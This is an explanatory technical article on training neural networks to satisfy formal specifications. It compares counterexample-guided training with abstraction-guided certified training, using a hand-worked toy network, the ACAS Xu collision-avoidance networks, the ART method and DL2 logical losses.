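# Abstraction-guided and counterexample-guided training of neural networks to meet formal specifications

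## Specifications, counterexamples and bounds

Neural networks are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training tunes those weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Some uses require more than a good fit. For instance, the designers of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft may require that the network never report "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is close ahead and approaching, whatever the exact speeds and angles. Such a requirement is a formal rule that applies to a whole set of inputs. Training networks to meet such rules draws on machine learning and on formal verification, the part of computer science that proves facts about programs.

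Researchers train networks to meet a formal specification in two main ways. In counterexample-guided training, they collect individual inputs on which the network breaks the specification and adjust the weights to correct the output there. Control researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). In abstraction-guided training, they compute an upper bound on how badly the network can break the specification anywhere in a region of inputs, and adjust the weights to lower that bound. Researchers working on image classifiers call this certified training. Both methods aim for a network with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. They differ in how often they achieve this, how much they reduce accuracy and how much computing time they take.

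### Why testing does not settle a rule

Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, a finite collection of examples kept out of training. A rule about distances, angles and speeds covers infinitely many inputs, so a network can answer every test example correctly and still break the rule somewhere between two of them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Reluplex* about the ACAS Xu networks, an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They judged that the 1.5 million simulated encounters included in earlier certification work were not enough to rule out faults in a network whose inputs vary continuously.

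If 1.5 million independent random draws turn up no fault, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that faults occur in fewer than about two draws per million. That would be good enough for many components, but the rule allows no faults at all. The estimate also holds only for inputs drawn the way the simulation drew them, and an attacker or an unusual flight path may produce inputs that cause faults far more often.

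Collecting more data does not remove the difficulty. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of robustness, the rule that a small change to an input should change the output only slightly. Even very accurate image classifiers break this rule, because pixel changes too small for a person to notice can alter their answers. The rule covers inputs that appear in no data set, so a network cannot learn it from data alone. Somebody has to write it down and either build it into the training or check it afterwards.

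### Properties and the programs that check them

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives definitions that fit most of the work in this field. A property is a pair of sets, X and Y, and a network N satisfies it if N(x) lies in Y for every input x in X. A specification is a set of properties, all of which the network must satisfy. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

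A bare yes or no is of little use in training, because gradient descent, the standard training method, needs a quantity that it can reduce in small steps. The violation serves this purpose. It is zero when the output lies in Y and positive when it does not, and it grows with the distance by which the output misses. A property holds exactly when the largest violation over X is zero, so checking a property amounts to solving an optimisation problem. (Boetius and colleagues use the mirror image, a "satisfaction function" that is negative for outputs outside Y, and look for its minimum.)

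A falsifier searches for counterexamples quickly but without guarantees. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from an input in X, takes a step in the direction that increases the violation fastest, and returns to the nearest point of X if the step has led outside. Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained 26 networks with planted counterexamples and counted as hidden only those that a series of strong attacks failed to find. In 22 of the networks, there were at least seven hidden counterexamples, which tended to lie very close to the network's decision boundary.

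A verifier can also prove that no counterexample exists. It either proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, or returns "unknown" because it ran out of time or its method was too imprecise. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest between verifiers. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned ten points, an "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. One set of 60 problems included counterexamples designed so that PGD would miss them. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that relies on PGD for its search, found none of them, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45. A computed proof still depends on the code that produced it, and the organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers on this set as incorrect.

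A proof may also fail to hold for the deployed network, because many verifiers model the network with exact real arithmetic, whereas in deployment it rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues list this mismatch among the field's unsolved problems. It matters most for outputs very close to the boundary of Y.

Verifiers and training methods that work on regions both rely on abstractions. An abstraction takes a region of inputs and computes a region of outputs that contains every output the network can produce from those inputs. The output region may also include outputs the network cannot produce. The certified bound is the largest violation of the specification anywhere in the output region.

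The simplest abstraction is interval bound propagation (IBP), which gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit and passes these limits from layer to layer using interval arithmetic. The sum [a, b] + [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the difference [a, b] − [c, d] is [a − d, b − c]. Multiplying by a positive constant scales both limits. Most networks in this field also use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and does the same to the limits of an interval.

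### The inequality behind the comparison

Falsifiers approach the worst violation from below and abstractions approach it from above. For any network and any property,

**largest violation at the points found ≤ true worst violation ≤ certified bound.**

The left-hand part holds because the points found are only some of the points in X, and the right-hand part holds because the abstraction includes every real output.

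Counterexample-guided training lowers the left-hand quantity. Even when that quantity reaches zero, the true worst violation can be any size, because the training has constrained only finitely many inputs. A verifier must then check the remaining inputs. Abstraction-guided training lowers the right-hand quantity, which the true worst violation cannot exceed. If this certified bound reaches zero, the property holds for every input in X. In *ART*, a method for training networks on certified bounds, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020) prove this for any sound abstraction.

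When the bound on the right-hand side is positive, the network may break the rule, or it may be safe and the abstraction too coarse to prove it. Training on such a bound can change weights that needed no change.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Lin and colleagues illustrate their method with a toy warning system for a car. The network receives a nearby object's relative speed v, which is positive when the object is approaching, and its direction θ in radians. It returns a score y1 for the action "Report" and a score y2 for "Ignore", and the system takes the action with the higher score. The system should not ignore an object in front of the car that is standing still or approaching, so y1 must exceed y2 for every v from 0 to 5 and every θ from 0.5 to 2.5.

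The network first computes p1 = v + 0.5θ and p2 = v − θ. ReLU turns these into q1 and q2. The scores are y1 = q1 − q2 and y2 = 0.5q1 + q2. The rule fails when the gap y2 − y1 is positive, so the gap, with negative values counted as zero, can serve as the violation. (Lin and colleagues divide it by √2 to obtain a geometric distance, which changes none of the comparisons below. A tie between the scores counts as zero violation.)

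At the point v = 4, θ = 1, the first layer gives p1 = 4.5 and p2 = 3. Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them. The scores are y1 = 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and y2 = 2.25 + 3 = 5.25. Since y2 is higher by 3.75, the system ignores an object that is approaching fast, which makes this point a counterexample.

The true worst gap takes a short calculation. Written in terms of the middle layer, the gap is y2 − y1 = 2q2 − 0.5q1. Since p1 is at least 0.25 throughout the region, q1 always equals p1. That leaves two cases for q2:

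- If v is at most θ, then q2 is zero and the gap is −0.5q1, which is negative. The rule holds.
- If v is greater than θ, then q2 = v − θ and the gap is 2(v − θ) − 0.5(v + 0.5θ) = 1.5v − 2.25θ. It grows with v and shrinks with θ, so it is largest at v = 5, θ = 0.5, where it equals 7.5 − 1.125 = 6.375.

The gap is positive wherever v exceeds 1.5θ, which is 55 per cent of the region's area, so counterexamples are plentiful here. PGD can move from the first one to the worst. At (4, 1) the gap rises by 1.5 per unit of v and falls by 2.25 per unit of θ. With a step size of 0.2, the search moves to (4.3, 0.55), where the gap is about 5.21. The next step would take θ below 0.5, so the search returns to the edge of the region at (4.6, 0.5), where the gap is 5.775. Two more steps reach the corner (5, 0.5), where the gap is at its true maximum.

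The same search can also fail on this network. Suppose it starts at (0.5, 2), where v is smaller than θ. The gap there is −0.5q1, which increases as both inputs get smaller, so the search decreases them until it stops at the corner (0, 0.5), where the gap is −0.125. It has found no counterexample, although more than half of the points in the region are counterexamples. Practical falsifiers therefore start from many random points, which makes such failures rarer but doesn't rule them out.

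Interval arithmetic handles the whole region in one pass:

- p1 = v + 0.5θ lies between 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 and 5 + 1.25 = 6.25.
- p2 = v − θ lies between 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 and 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.
- ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged, so q1 lies in [0.25, 6.25]. It raises the lower limit of the second to zero, so q2 lies in [0, 4.5].
- y1 = q1 − q2 lies between 0.25 − 4.5 = −4.25 and 6.25 − 0 = 6.25.
- y2 = 0.5q1 + q2 lies between 0.125 + 0 = 0.125 and 3.125 + 4.5 = 7.625.
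- The gap y2 − y1 is therefore at most 7.625 − (−4.25) = 11.875.

| Quantity | At (4, 1) | At the worst point (5, 0.5) | Interval over the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 4.5 | 5.25 | [0.25, 6.25] |
| p2 | 3 | 4.5 | [−2.5, 4.5] |
| q1 | 4.5 | 5.25 | [0.25, 6.25] |
| q2 | 3 | 4.5 | [0, 4.5] |
| y1 (Report) | 1.5 | 0.75 | [−4.25, 6.25] |
| y2 (Ignore) | 5.25 | 7.125 | [0.125, 7.625] |
| Gap y2 − y1 | 3.75 | 6.375 | at most 11.875 |

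For this network the inequality is 3.75 ≤ 6.375 ≤ 11.875. The bound is almost twice the true worst value because intervals do not capture how quantities depend on each other. The upper limit of y2 uses q1 = 6.25, while the lower limit of y1 uses q1 = 0.25. Bounding 2q2 − 0.5q1 directly removes this contradiction and gives 9 − 0.125 = 8.875. The remaining excess of 2.5 has a similar cause one layer earlier, since q2 reaches its maximum only at v = 5 and q1 its minimum only at v = 0. In this region y1 never falls below 0.25. A training step aimed at lowering the bound of 11.875 therefore works partly against outputs that the network cannot produce.

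The bound gives a false alarm in a smaller region containing only slow objects, with v between 0 and 0.5 and θ as before. Here v never exceeds θ, so q2 is zero, y1 equals q1 and y2 equals half of q1. The network obeys the rule everywhere in this region, and the gap never rises above −0.125. However, interval arithmetic gives a range of [0.25, 1.75] for both q1 and y1 and [0.125, 0.875] for y2, so the bound on the gap is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625. Splitting a region into smaller pieces, known as refinement, tightens such bounds but requires more computation.

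### The ACAS Xu networks

The hand calculation worked because two ReLUs allow at most four combinations of "active" and "inactive". A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz and colleagues show that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The ACAS Xu networks they used as a test case have become the standard example for properties beyond robustness.

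The system replaces a lookup table of about two gigabytes with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). It has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which the intruder appears, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each follow. The five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. Unlike in the toy network, the lowest score determines the advisory.

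Ten published properties describe what the networks should do. Property 3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" will not have the lowest score. The formal version specifies a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. A suitable measure of violation is the amount by which the "clear of conflict" score falls below the lowest of the other four.

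Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 networks to which they applied it. Property 8, which limits the advisories that may follow a "weak left" when vertical separation is large, failed on the one network they checked. The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already shown, and the planned remedy was to retrain the network. Property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 of the 36 networks checked. These failures reflected a flaw in the property, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory and this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. A count of "unsafe" ACAS Xu networks that includes property 2 therefore overstates the danger.

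The time needed for such proofs has fallen steeply. In 2017, the 41 successful proofs of property 1 took 394,517 seconds in total (about four and a half days), and attempts on four other networks timed out. At VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This made 186 problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds. According to Ladner and colleagues, three programs settled all 186, and the property held in 139 and failed in 47.

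The same contest also showed how many problems the two outer quantities of the inequality can settle on their own. SuperSimple runs PGD and then computes certified bounds over the whole region, without splitting it. It refuted 38 of the 47 false properties and proved 54 of the 139 true ones. In the other 94 problems, half of the total, the search found no violation and the bound stayed above zero. SuperSimple's bounds are tighter than plain intervals, so IBP alone would have left at least as many open. The stronger programs settle more problems largely through branch and bound, repeatedly splitting a problem and setting aside each part they have proved.

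### What to measure

The number of properties proved is not enough to compare two training methods, because a useless network can satisfy a rule. In the toy example, a network that always outputs "Report" obeys the rule and has a certified bound of zero, but it warns the driver about everything. An aircraft controller that never outputs "clear of conflict" satisfies properties 3 and 4 but keeps turning the aircraft unnecessarily. Researchers therefore also measure how much of its ordinary performance the network keeps. For a classifier, this is its accuracy on test examples, and for a controller it may be the reward it collects or the size of the region in which it works safely.

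Comparisons of computing time need the same care, and should include the final proof, because the two methods spend time at different stages. A round of counterexample-guided training can be quick if a falsifier supplies the points, but the method always needs a verifier at the end, and that final proof may take longer than all the training before it. Abstraction-guided training adds computation at every step, because even plain interval bounds need two numbers per neuron where an ordinary pass needs one. If the bound reaches zero, the proof is complete when training stops; otherwise a verifier has to finish it.

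## Aircraft collision avoidance: the ART experiment

The toy warning system comes from a paper whose main test case was the ACAS Xu networks. In it, Lin and colleagues trained networks on certified bounds and, for comparison, retrained eight of them on sampled points and on counterexamples. Earlier methods based on certified bounds trained networks on fixed regions. ART (abstraction refinement-guided training) also splits the regions during training.

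### How ART trains a network

ART needs a network, a set of labelled training examples and a list of regions, which at first are simply the input sets of the properties. Each round then consists of five steps:

1. For every region, compute the abstraction's output region and find the output in it that lies furthest from the outputs the rule allows. That distance is the region's certified bound.
2. Add up the bounds of all regions. Add the ordinary training loss, which measures how badly the network's answers on the training examples miss their labels.
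3. Stop if the sum of the bounds is zero and the ordinary loss is below a chosen limit.
4. Otherwise, change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the joint loss fastest.
5. Take the k regions with the largest bounds, cut each in half along one input, and put the halves back on the list.

The ordinary loss in step 2 steers training away from useless solutions, such as a network that always outputs "Report". Step 4 works because an abstraction computes its limits from the weights using sums, products, maxima and minima, and standard machine-learning software can differentiate these.

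Step 5 cuts a region along only one input at a time because halving an ACAS Xu region along all five inputs would produce 32 regions. To choose the input, ART multiplies the region's width along each input by the rate at which the bound changes along that input, then picks the input with the largest product.

In the toy network, the interval bound on the gap was 11.875 over speeds v from 0 to 5 and directions θ from 0.5 to 2.5. Lowering the upper limit of v by one unit reduces this bound by 2.5, and raising the lower limit by one unit reduces it by 1. For θ, the reductions are 0.25 and 2.5. Adding each input's two reductions and multiplying by the width of its range gives 3.5 × 5 = 17.5 for v and 2.75 × 2 = 5.5 for θ, so v is the better input to split. Splitting v at 2.5 leaves two regions with bounds of 5.625 and 9.375, whereas splitting θ at 1.5 would have left bounds of 11.625 and 9.375.

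Cutting both inputs produces four regions:

| Speed v | Direction θ | Interval bound on the gap | True worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.375 | 2.625 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.375 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 9.125 | 6.375 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 6.875 | 4.125 |

The largest bound is now 9.125, which matches the figure Lin and colleagues give after bisection (they divide both bounds by √2). Halving the widths reduced the bound's excess over the true worst gap from 5.5 in the uncut region to 2.75 in each quarter.

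Further cuts would shrink the error again but could not bring the bounds to zero, because every quarter contains real counterexamples, which only a change of weights can remove. The next table shows how fast the gap rises as each of the four output weights increases, for the bound over the uncut region, for the bound over the worst quarter, and at the true worst point, (5, 0.5).

| Weight | Current value | Uncut region | Worst quarter | True worst point |
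|---|---|---|---|---|
| from q1 to Report | 1 | −0.25 | −2.75 | −5.25 |
| from q2 to Report | −1 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| from q1 to Ignore | 0.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| from q2 to Ignore | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The first row shows how a loose bound misdirects training. At the true worst point, increasing the weight from q1 to Report is one of the two most effective changes. Training on the unsplit region barely changes this weight, because the interval calculation combines the largest q2 with the smallest q1, and these values never occur together. In the worst quarter, the rate for this weight is already about half of what it should be. Splitting the region therefore improves the direction of training as well as the chance of a proof.

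Even the crude direction helps here. One step on these four weights, with a learning rate of 0.01 and without the ordinary loss, lowers the bound over the uncut region from 11.875 to about 11.08 and the true worst gap from 6.375 to about 5.63. In Lin and colleagues' run on this network, training reached zero after 11 rounds, with 76 regions on the list.

### Why zero is a proof, and why training may never reach it

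A certified bound of zero proves that the property holds on its region. Bounds cannot be negative, so if they add up to zero, each is zero. Cutting a region in half loses no inputs, so the regions on the list still cover each property's whole input set. A sum of zero therefore proves that the network satisfies each property on every input in that property's set.

When the sum of the bounds is above zero, a rise in it does not by itself show that the network has become worse. In the toy network, splitting both input ranges lowers the largest bound, yet the four new bounds add up to 24.5, more than twice the original 11.875.

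Lin and colleagues' theorem applies only if training brings the loss on the bounds to zero, which the method does not guarantee. Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the joint loss even though a distant setting would lower it. The ordinary loss can also conflict with the loss on the bounds if a training label contradicts a property. And a network may satisfy all its properties by such a small margin that proving it would take more regions than the computer can handle.

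### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

For the experiments, Lin and colleagues replaced intervals with DeepPoly, an abstraction that keeps track of how quantities depend on each other by bounding each neuron with linear expressions in the neurons before it. On the toy network, this removes the whole excess. Since p2 lies between −2.5 and 4.5, q2 = ReLU(p2) is never above the line 9/14 × (p2 + 2.5). Substituting this line for q2 in the gap, 2q2 − 0.5q1, gives an expression with a maximum of 6.375, at v = 5, θ = 0.5, which is exactly the true worst gap. In networks with six layers of 50 neurons, the errors of many such lines add up, and splitting still helps.

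The training data for the original ACAS Xu networks are not public, so Lin and colleagues drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points uniformly from the input space and labelled each with the original network's advisory. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the original network, which scores 100 per cent by definition. Training started from the published weights where available and ran for up to 100 epochs, or passes through the data. In the runs with refinement, the program split the properties into up to 5,000 regions before changing any weights, then split up to 200 of the worst regions in each epoch.

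They reported 36 of the 45 networks, which earlier verification had found unsafe, separately from the nine that had already satisfied their properties:

| Networks | Refinement | Proved safe | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | yes | 100% | 90.38% | 96.10% | 98.70% |
| 36 unsafe | no | 94.44% | 87.88% | 94.45% | 98.22% |
| 9 safe | yes | 100% | 93.82% | 96.25% | 99.92% |
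| 9 safe | no | 88.89% | 86.32% | 94.29% | 99.92% |

With refinement, every network was proved safe after training. Without it, the percentages correspond to proofs for 34 of the 36 initially unsafe networks and eight of the nine initially safe ones. Either training made the ninth safe network unsafe, or the bounds over unsplit regions were too loose to prove that it was still safe.

Refinement also raised mean accuracy, by 1.65 percentage points on the unsafe networks and 1.96 on the safe ones. It increased the average training time per network from 57.85 to 69.39 seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, all 45 networks take about 52 minutes, including the proofs.

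In an earlier version of the paper, from July 2019, Lin and colleagues tested how the number of regions affected eight networks. With fixed regions, accuracy fluctuated between epochs and often fell substantially below that of a network trained without the properties. Starting from 100, 1,000 or 5,000 regions improved accuracy, and with 5,000 it was in many cases higher than without the properties. Lin and colleagues attribute these gains to training on both goals at once. The final version reports no such gain over the original networks, and could not, because it measures accuracy as agreement with those networks, which cannot exceed 100%.

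### Did the rules cost the accuracy?

On average, ART's networks disagreed with the originals on almost 4 per cent of the test points, or nearly 200 of 5,000. The test points are spread evenly over the whole input space, so the figure doesn't show how often an aircraft in real traffic would receive a different advisory. It does raise the question of whether making the networks safe requires this much disagreement.

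Lin and colleagues included the nine safe networks because some of the test labels for an unsafe network may themselves be unsafe. The safe networks had nothing to correct and still lost 3.75 points of accuracy on average, which suggests that unsafe labels do not fully explain the loss.

Most of the unsafe networks could also have been corrected without changing their advisories. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) reports that 34 of the 36 failures among the published networks concern property 2 (one fewer than Katz and colleagues counted), with one each for properties 7 and 8. Since property 2 concerns only the worst-rated advisory, a network can satisfy it by swapping the bottom two scores, which leaves the top advisory unchanged, and the labels record only the top advisory. Correcting a violation of property 8, however, changes the advisory, because the property limits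 which advisories the network may give.

A different technique supports this reading. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a final step that checks the network's scores each time it runs and reorders them if they break a rule, keeping the top advisory wherever the rules allow. Added to the 45 original networks, the step guaranteed all the relevant properties among the nine it can express. The corrected networks agreed with the originals on 100 per cent of test points drawn in the same way, and none of those points contained a violation that forced a different advisory. The check adds about 0.26 milliseconds to each answer and handles only rules about the order of the scores.

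A network can therefore satisfy the rules and agree with the original on the test points, so ART's loss of accuracy came from the training. Loose bounds explain part of that loss, since refinement recovered 1.5 to 2 points. Some of the rest may come from retraining on only 10,000 sampled points. A control run on the same samples without the properties would have separated the two causes, but the final paper doesn't report one.

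Later papers have used ART as a baseline, but they offer less independent confirmation of its results than their tables suggest. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* lists ART with 36 of 36 unsafe networks proved safe at a mean accuracy of 94.4 per cent, and nine of nine safe networks at 94.3 per cent. These accuracies match Lin and colleagues' runs without refinement, but the counts of safe networks match their runs with refinement. The most likely explanation is that the table combines published numbers from two different rows. If so, ART's loss of accuracy, which the paper gives as "nearly 6 percentage points", should be just under 4.

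*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) reproduces a second set of figures for ART, taken from the work on Veritex, a repair tool that computes the exact output region of a network. Accuracy ranged from 89.08 to 98.06 per cent without refinement and from 88.82 to 95.85 per cent with it. These numbers differ from those of Lin and colleagues, as one would expect from a fresh run. Both ends of the range were lower with refinement, which casts some doubt on the accuracy gain in the original experiment, although the ranges do not show how the means compare. Refinement made training about 22 per cent longer on the two networks listed, close to the 20 per cent in the original.

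Veritex's own results fit the view that loose bounds reduce accuracy. It used exact regions to repair the three networks in the comparison, and the repaired networks scored 100 per cent on the test data. The repairs took about 5 seconds for the easy network, 2,167 seconds for one of the hard ones and more than three hours for the other. ART, which uses approximate bounds, took under 90 seconds on each of the two networks for which the paper gives times.

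### Collision Detection: properties left without a proof

In Lin and colleagues' second test, on the Collision Detection data set, training did not bring the loss to zero. The network receives six numbers describing the distance, speeds and directions of two vehicles on curved paths and predicts whether they will collide. The data set comes with 500 robustness properties, each of which requires the network to give the same answer everywhere in a small box around one particular input.

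Lin and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 50, 128 and 50 neurons and compared it with the network published with the data set:

| Network | Properties proved | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published with the data set | 328 of 500 | 99.87% | not given |
| ART with refinement | 481 of 500 | 96.83% | 583 seconds |
| ART without refinement | 420 of 500 | 86.3% | 419 seconds |

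Refinement made a much larger difference here than on ACAS Xu. It proved 61 more properties and raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but training took 39 per cent longer. After 100 epochs, training had settled in a local minimum with 19 properties still unproved. Some of these may hold, so the number satisfied is between 481 and 500. A verifier could have determined which of the 19 hold.

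The properties themselves did not force the three-point drop either. With the self-correcting step applied, the published network was guaranteed to satisfy all 500 and had an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, and no test point violated any of them. But such a step can look up whether an input lies in one of the 500 boxes and return the required answer. ART has to find a single set of weights that satisfies all the properties at once, which is harder.

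### ART against sampled points and counterexamples

Lin and colleagues also tested whether training on individual points would have produced the same safe networks. They chose eight ACAS Xu networks that together cover all ten properties and retrained them in two ways. In one, they added 5,000 points sampled from the properties' input sets to the training data. In the other, they added all the counterexamples that the verifier ReluVal returned for the properties. Both methods kept the original training points to preserve accuracy. For the added points, the loss was the distance from the network's output to the outputs the property allows.

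Both versions failed to enforce the properties in most cases and considerably reduced accuracy in some. Lin and colleagues stopped the counterexample runs after 20 epochs because they saw no further improvement. They published the results for the individual networks as a chart and keep the logs with the code. They concluded from this experiment that it is hard to produce safe networks with a counterexample-guided loop and that training on an abstraction works better.

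The 2019 version describes an earlier attempt at such a loop, which failed. At the start of each epoch, ReluVal checked one network against properties 1 to 4 for about 10 seconds. It returned at most four new counterexamples, which the researchers added to those from earlier epochs and the 10,000 ordinary training points. The properties only exclude some advisories, so a counterexample has no single correct label. The researchers therefore accepted every advisory except the one the network had wrongly given. After one epoch, the network gave the same advisory for every input, and it had not recovered when the researchers ended the experiment after ten epochs.

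They attribute this to the small number of counterexamples. At most forty points were collected over ten epochs, which is few compared with 10,000. If all points count equally, the first four carry 0.04 per cent of the weight. But this would better explain a network whose existing faults remain than one that loses its ability to classify. A collapse within one epoch suggests a problem with the loss function or the learning rate, and the final version did replace that loss with the distance.

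The final experiment is better designed, but it tests only one way of using counterexamples. A verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds for a property, whereas a falsifier started from many random points can supply thousands. Researchers can also give counterexamples more weight, choose better targets for them, or have a verifier look for the worst violation instead of any violation. Lin and colleagues report none of these variations. Their two methods also had different starting points, because ART could divide the properties into 5,000 regions before the first weight update, while the counterexample loop began with the counterexamples ReluVal returned.

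The training labels explain little of the difference, even though they came from networks that themselves break the rules. For property 2, by far the most frequent failure, the labels are compatible with the rule. Only one of the published networks fails property 7 and one fails property 8, so the labels and the rules can directly conflict over the advisory for at most two of the eight networks. ART trained on labels from the same source and still reached a proof of safety for all 36 initially unsafe networks.

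Training on sampled points can work better when the targets are better chosen. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* describes BIRDNN, a repair method that takes new targets for rule-breaking samples from the network's own correct behaviour. For each wrong output, BIRDNN finds the nearest correct outputs and uses their average, or the single nearest one if the average would break the rule. It retrained three ACAS Xu networks with 10,000 points, a tenth of them rule-breaking, which took between 1.3 and 175 seconds. The retrained networks scored 100 per cent on 5,000 test points that included both kinds. This is evidence, though not proof of the kind ART provides, that training on sampled points can correct errors without damaging the network's correct behaviour.

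A later result contradicts the broader conclusion more directly. Boetius and colleagues followed *SpecRepair* (2021), which combines counterexamples with a final check by a verifier. They repaired 28 to 34 of the 34 ACAS Xu cases, depending on how they searched for counterexamples, and the repaired networks had a median agreement of about 99.5 per cent with the originals.

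## Logical rules as training losses at sampled points: DL2 and its successors

When Lin and colleagues retrained ACAS Xu networks on individual points, they measured each error as the distance from the network's output to the outputs the rule allowed. A rule that joins several conditions with "and", "or" and "not" needs a loss that reflects how they combine, and designing one by hand for each rule is error-prone. *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) translates formulas into losses mechanically. Researchers now call such a translation a differentiable logic, and call training on the resulting losses property-driven training.

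### From a formula to a loss

DL2 starts from comparisons between quantities, such as two output scores, and builds up the loss of the whole formula:

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b if this is positive, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

DL2 has no separate operation for "not", so it moves the negation inwards until it reaches a comparison. For example, "not (A and B)" becomes "not A, or not B", and "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a". A strict comparison has the same loss as a non-strict one, plus a fixed penalty if the two sides are equal. Losses are never negative, so a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and a product is zero only if at least one part is. From this, Fischer and colleagues prove that a formula's loss at a given point is zero exactly when the formula holds there.

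At v = 4, θ = 1, the toy warning system scores "Report" at 1.5 and "Ignore" at 5.25, so the rule "Ignore ≤ Report" has a DL2 loss of 3.75. Suppose the designers also require the "Ignore" score to be at most 4, a condition with a loss of 1.25. Joining the two conditions with "and" adds their losses, giving 3.75 + 1.25 = 5, and joining them with "or" multiplies them, giving 3.75 × 1.25 ≈ 4.69. If training lowers the "Ignore" score to 4, the first loss drops to 2.5 and the second to zero. The "and" loss is then 2.5 and the "or" loss is zero, so only the "or" rule holds.

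The two operations also affect training differently. A small cut in either part of a sum lowers the loss by the same amount, but in a product the effect of cutting one part is proportional to the size of the other. A small cut in the 1.25 therefore lowers the loss three times as much as the same cut in the 3.75. Training on an "or" thus concentrates on the condition closest to holding, which is sensible because only one condition needs to hold.

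A logically reasonable translation of a rule can still have zero gradient at points that violate the rule. Fischer and colleagues give the example of requiring two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, to both equal 1. Probabilistic Soft Logic, an older system, translates this requirement into max(x + y − 1, 0). This function is flat at x = y = 0.2, so gradient descent cannot change either number. DL2's loss at that point is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, and it falls as either number rises.

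### Searching for the worst point

The loss needs a particular input, so DL2 looks for one that breaks the rule. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, use PGD to search the allowed set for an input that breaks the rule.
3. Compute the rule's loss at the input found, add the ordinary training loss, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.

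The search in part 2 minimises the loss of the *negated* rule, which lets it make progress from an input where the rule holds. At v = 2, θ = 1.5, the toy network scores "Report" at 2.25 and "Ignore" at 1.875. The rule's own loss is zero there and at all nearby points, so a search that maximised this loss would not move. The negated rule, "Report < Ignore", has a loss of 0.375 and a nonzero gradient. One gradient step with step size 0.2 leads to v = 2.3, θ = 1.05, where "Ignore" outscores "Report" by about 1.09.

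Fischer and colleagues use PGD to enforce the limits of the allowed set instead of adding them to the loss. If the loss included a term for staying within a given distance of the image, that term could differ greatly in scale from the rule's term, and gradient descent would tend to reduce only one of them.

Random sampling would take less computation than a search, but it rarely finds the bad inputs in a set with many dimensions. Consider a score that is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with equal-sized weights. If every pixel changes by a random amount up to some limit, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 16 times the largest change one pixel can cause. A search that moves every pixel to the limit in the harmful direction changes the score by 784 times that largest single-pixel change, almost 50 times as much as random sampling typically does.

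Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues measured the difference on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025). Their rule allowed no output to change by more than 0.05 when each pixel changed by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network satisfied the rule on 85.64 per cent of random samples but only 0.49 per cent of the samples that PGD found. After training with DL2, these figures rose to 98.08 and 92.38 per cent, while accuracy fell from 99.30 to 96.96 per cent.

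The search matters for training as well as for testing. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) report that the rules had little effect in their earlier experiments, which applied them only to examples in the training set. The training set did not necessarily contain enough counterexamples to learn from, so they added a PGD search outside it.

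### What DL2 achieved in 2019

Fischer and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Four of their rules covered inputs outside the training set:

- Robustness: when the pixels change slightly, the correct class must keep a high probability.
- Lipschitz: for inputs near two given images, the distance between the outputs must stay below a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs.
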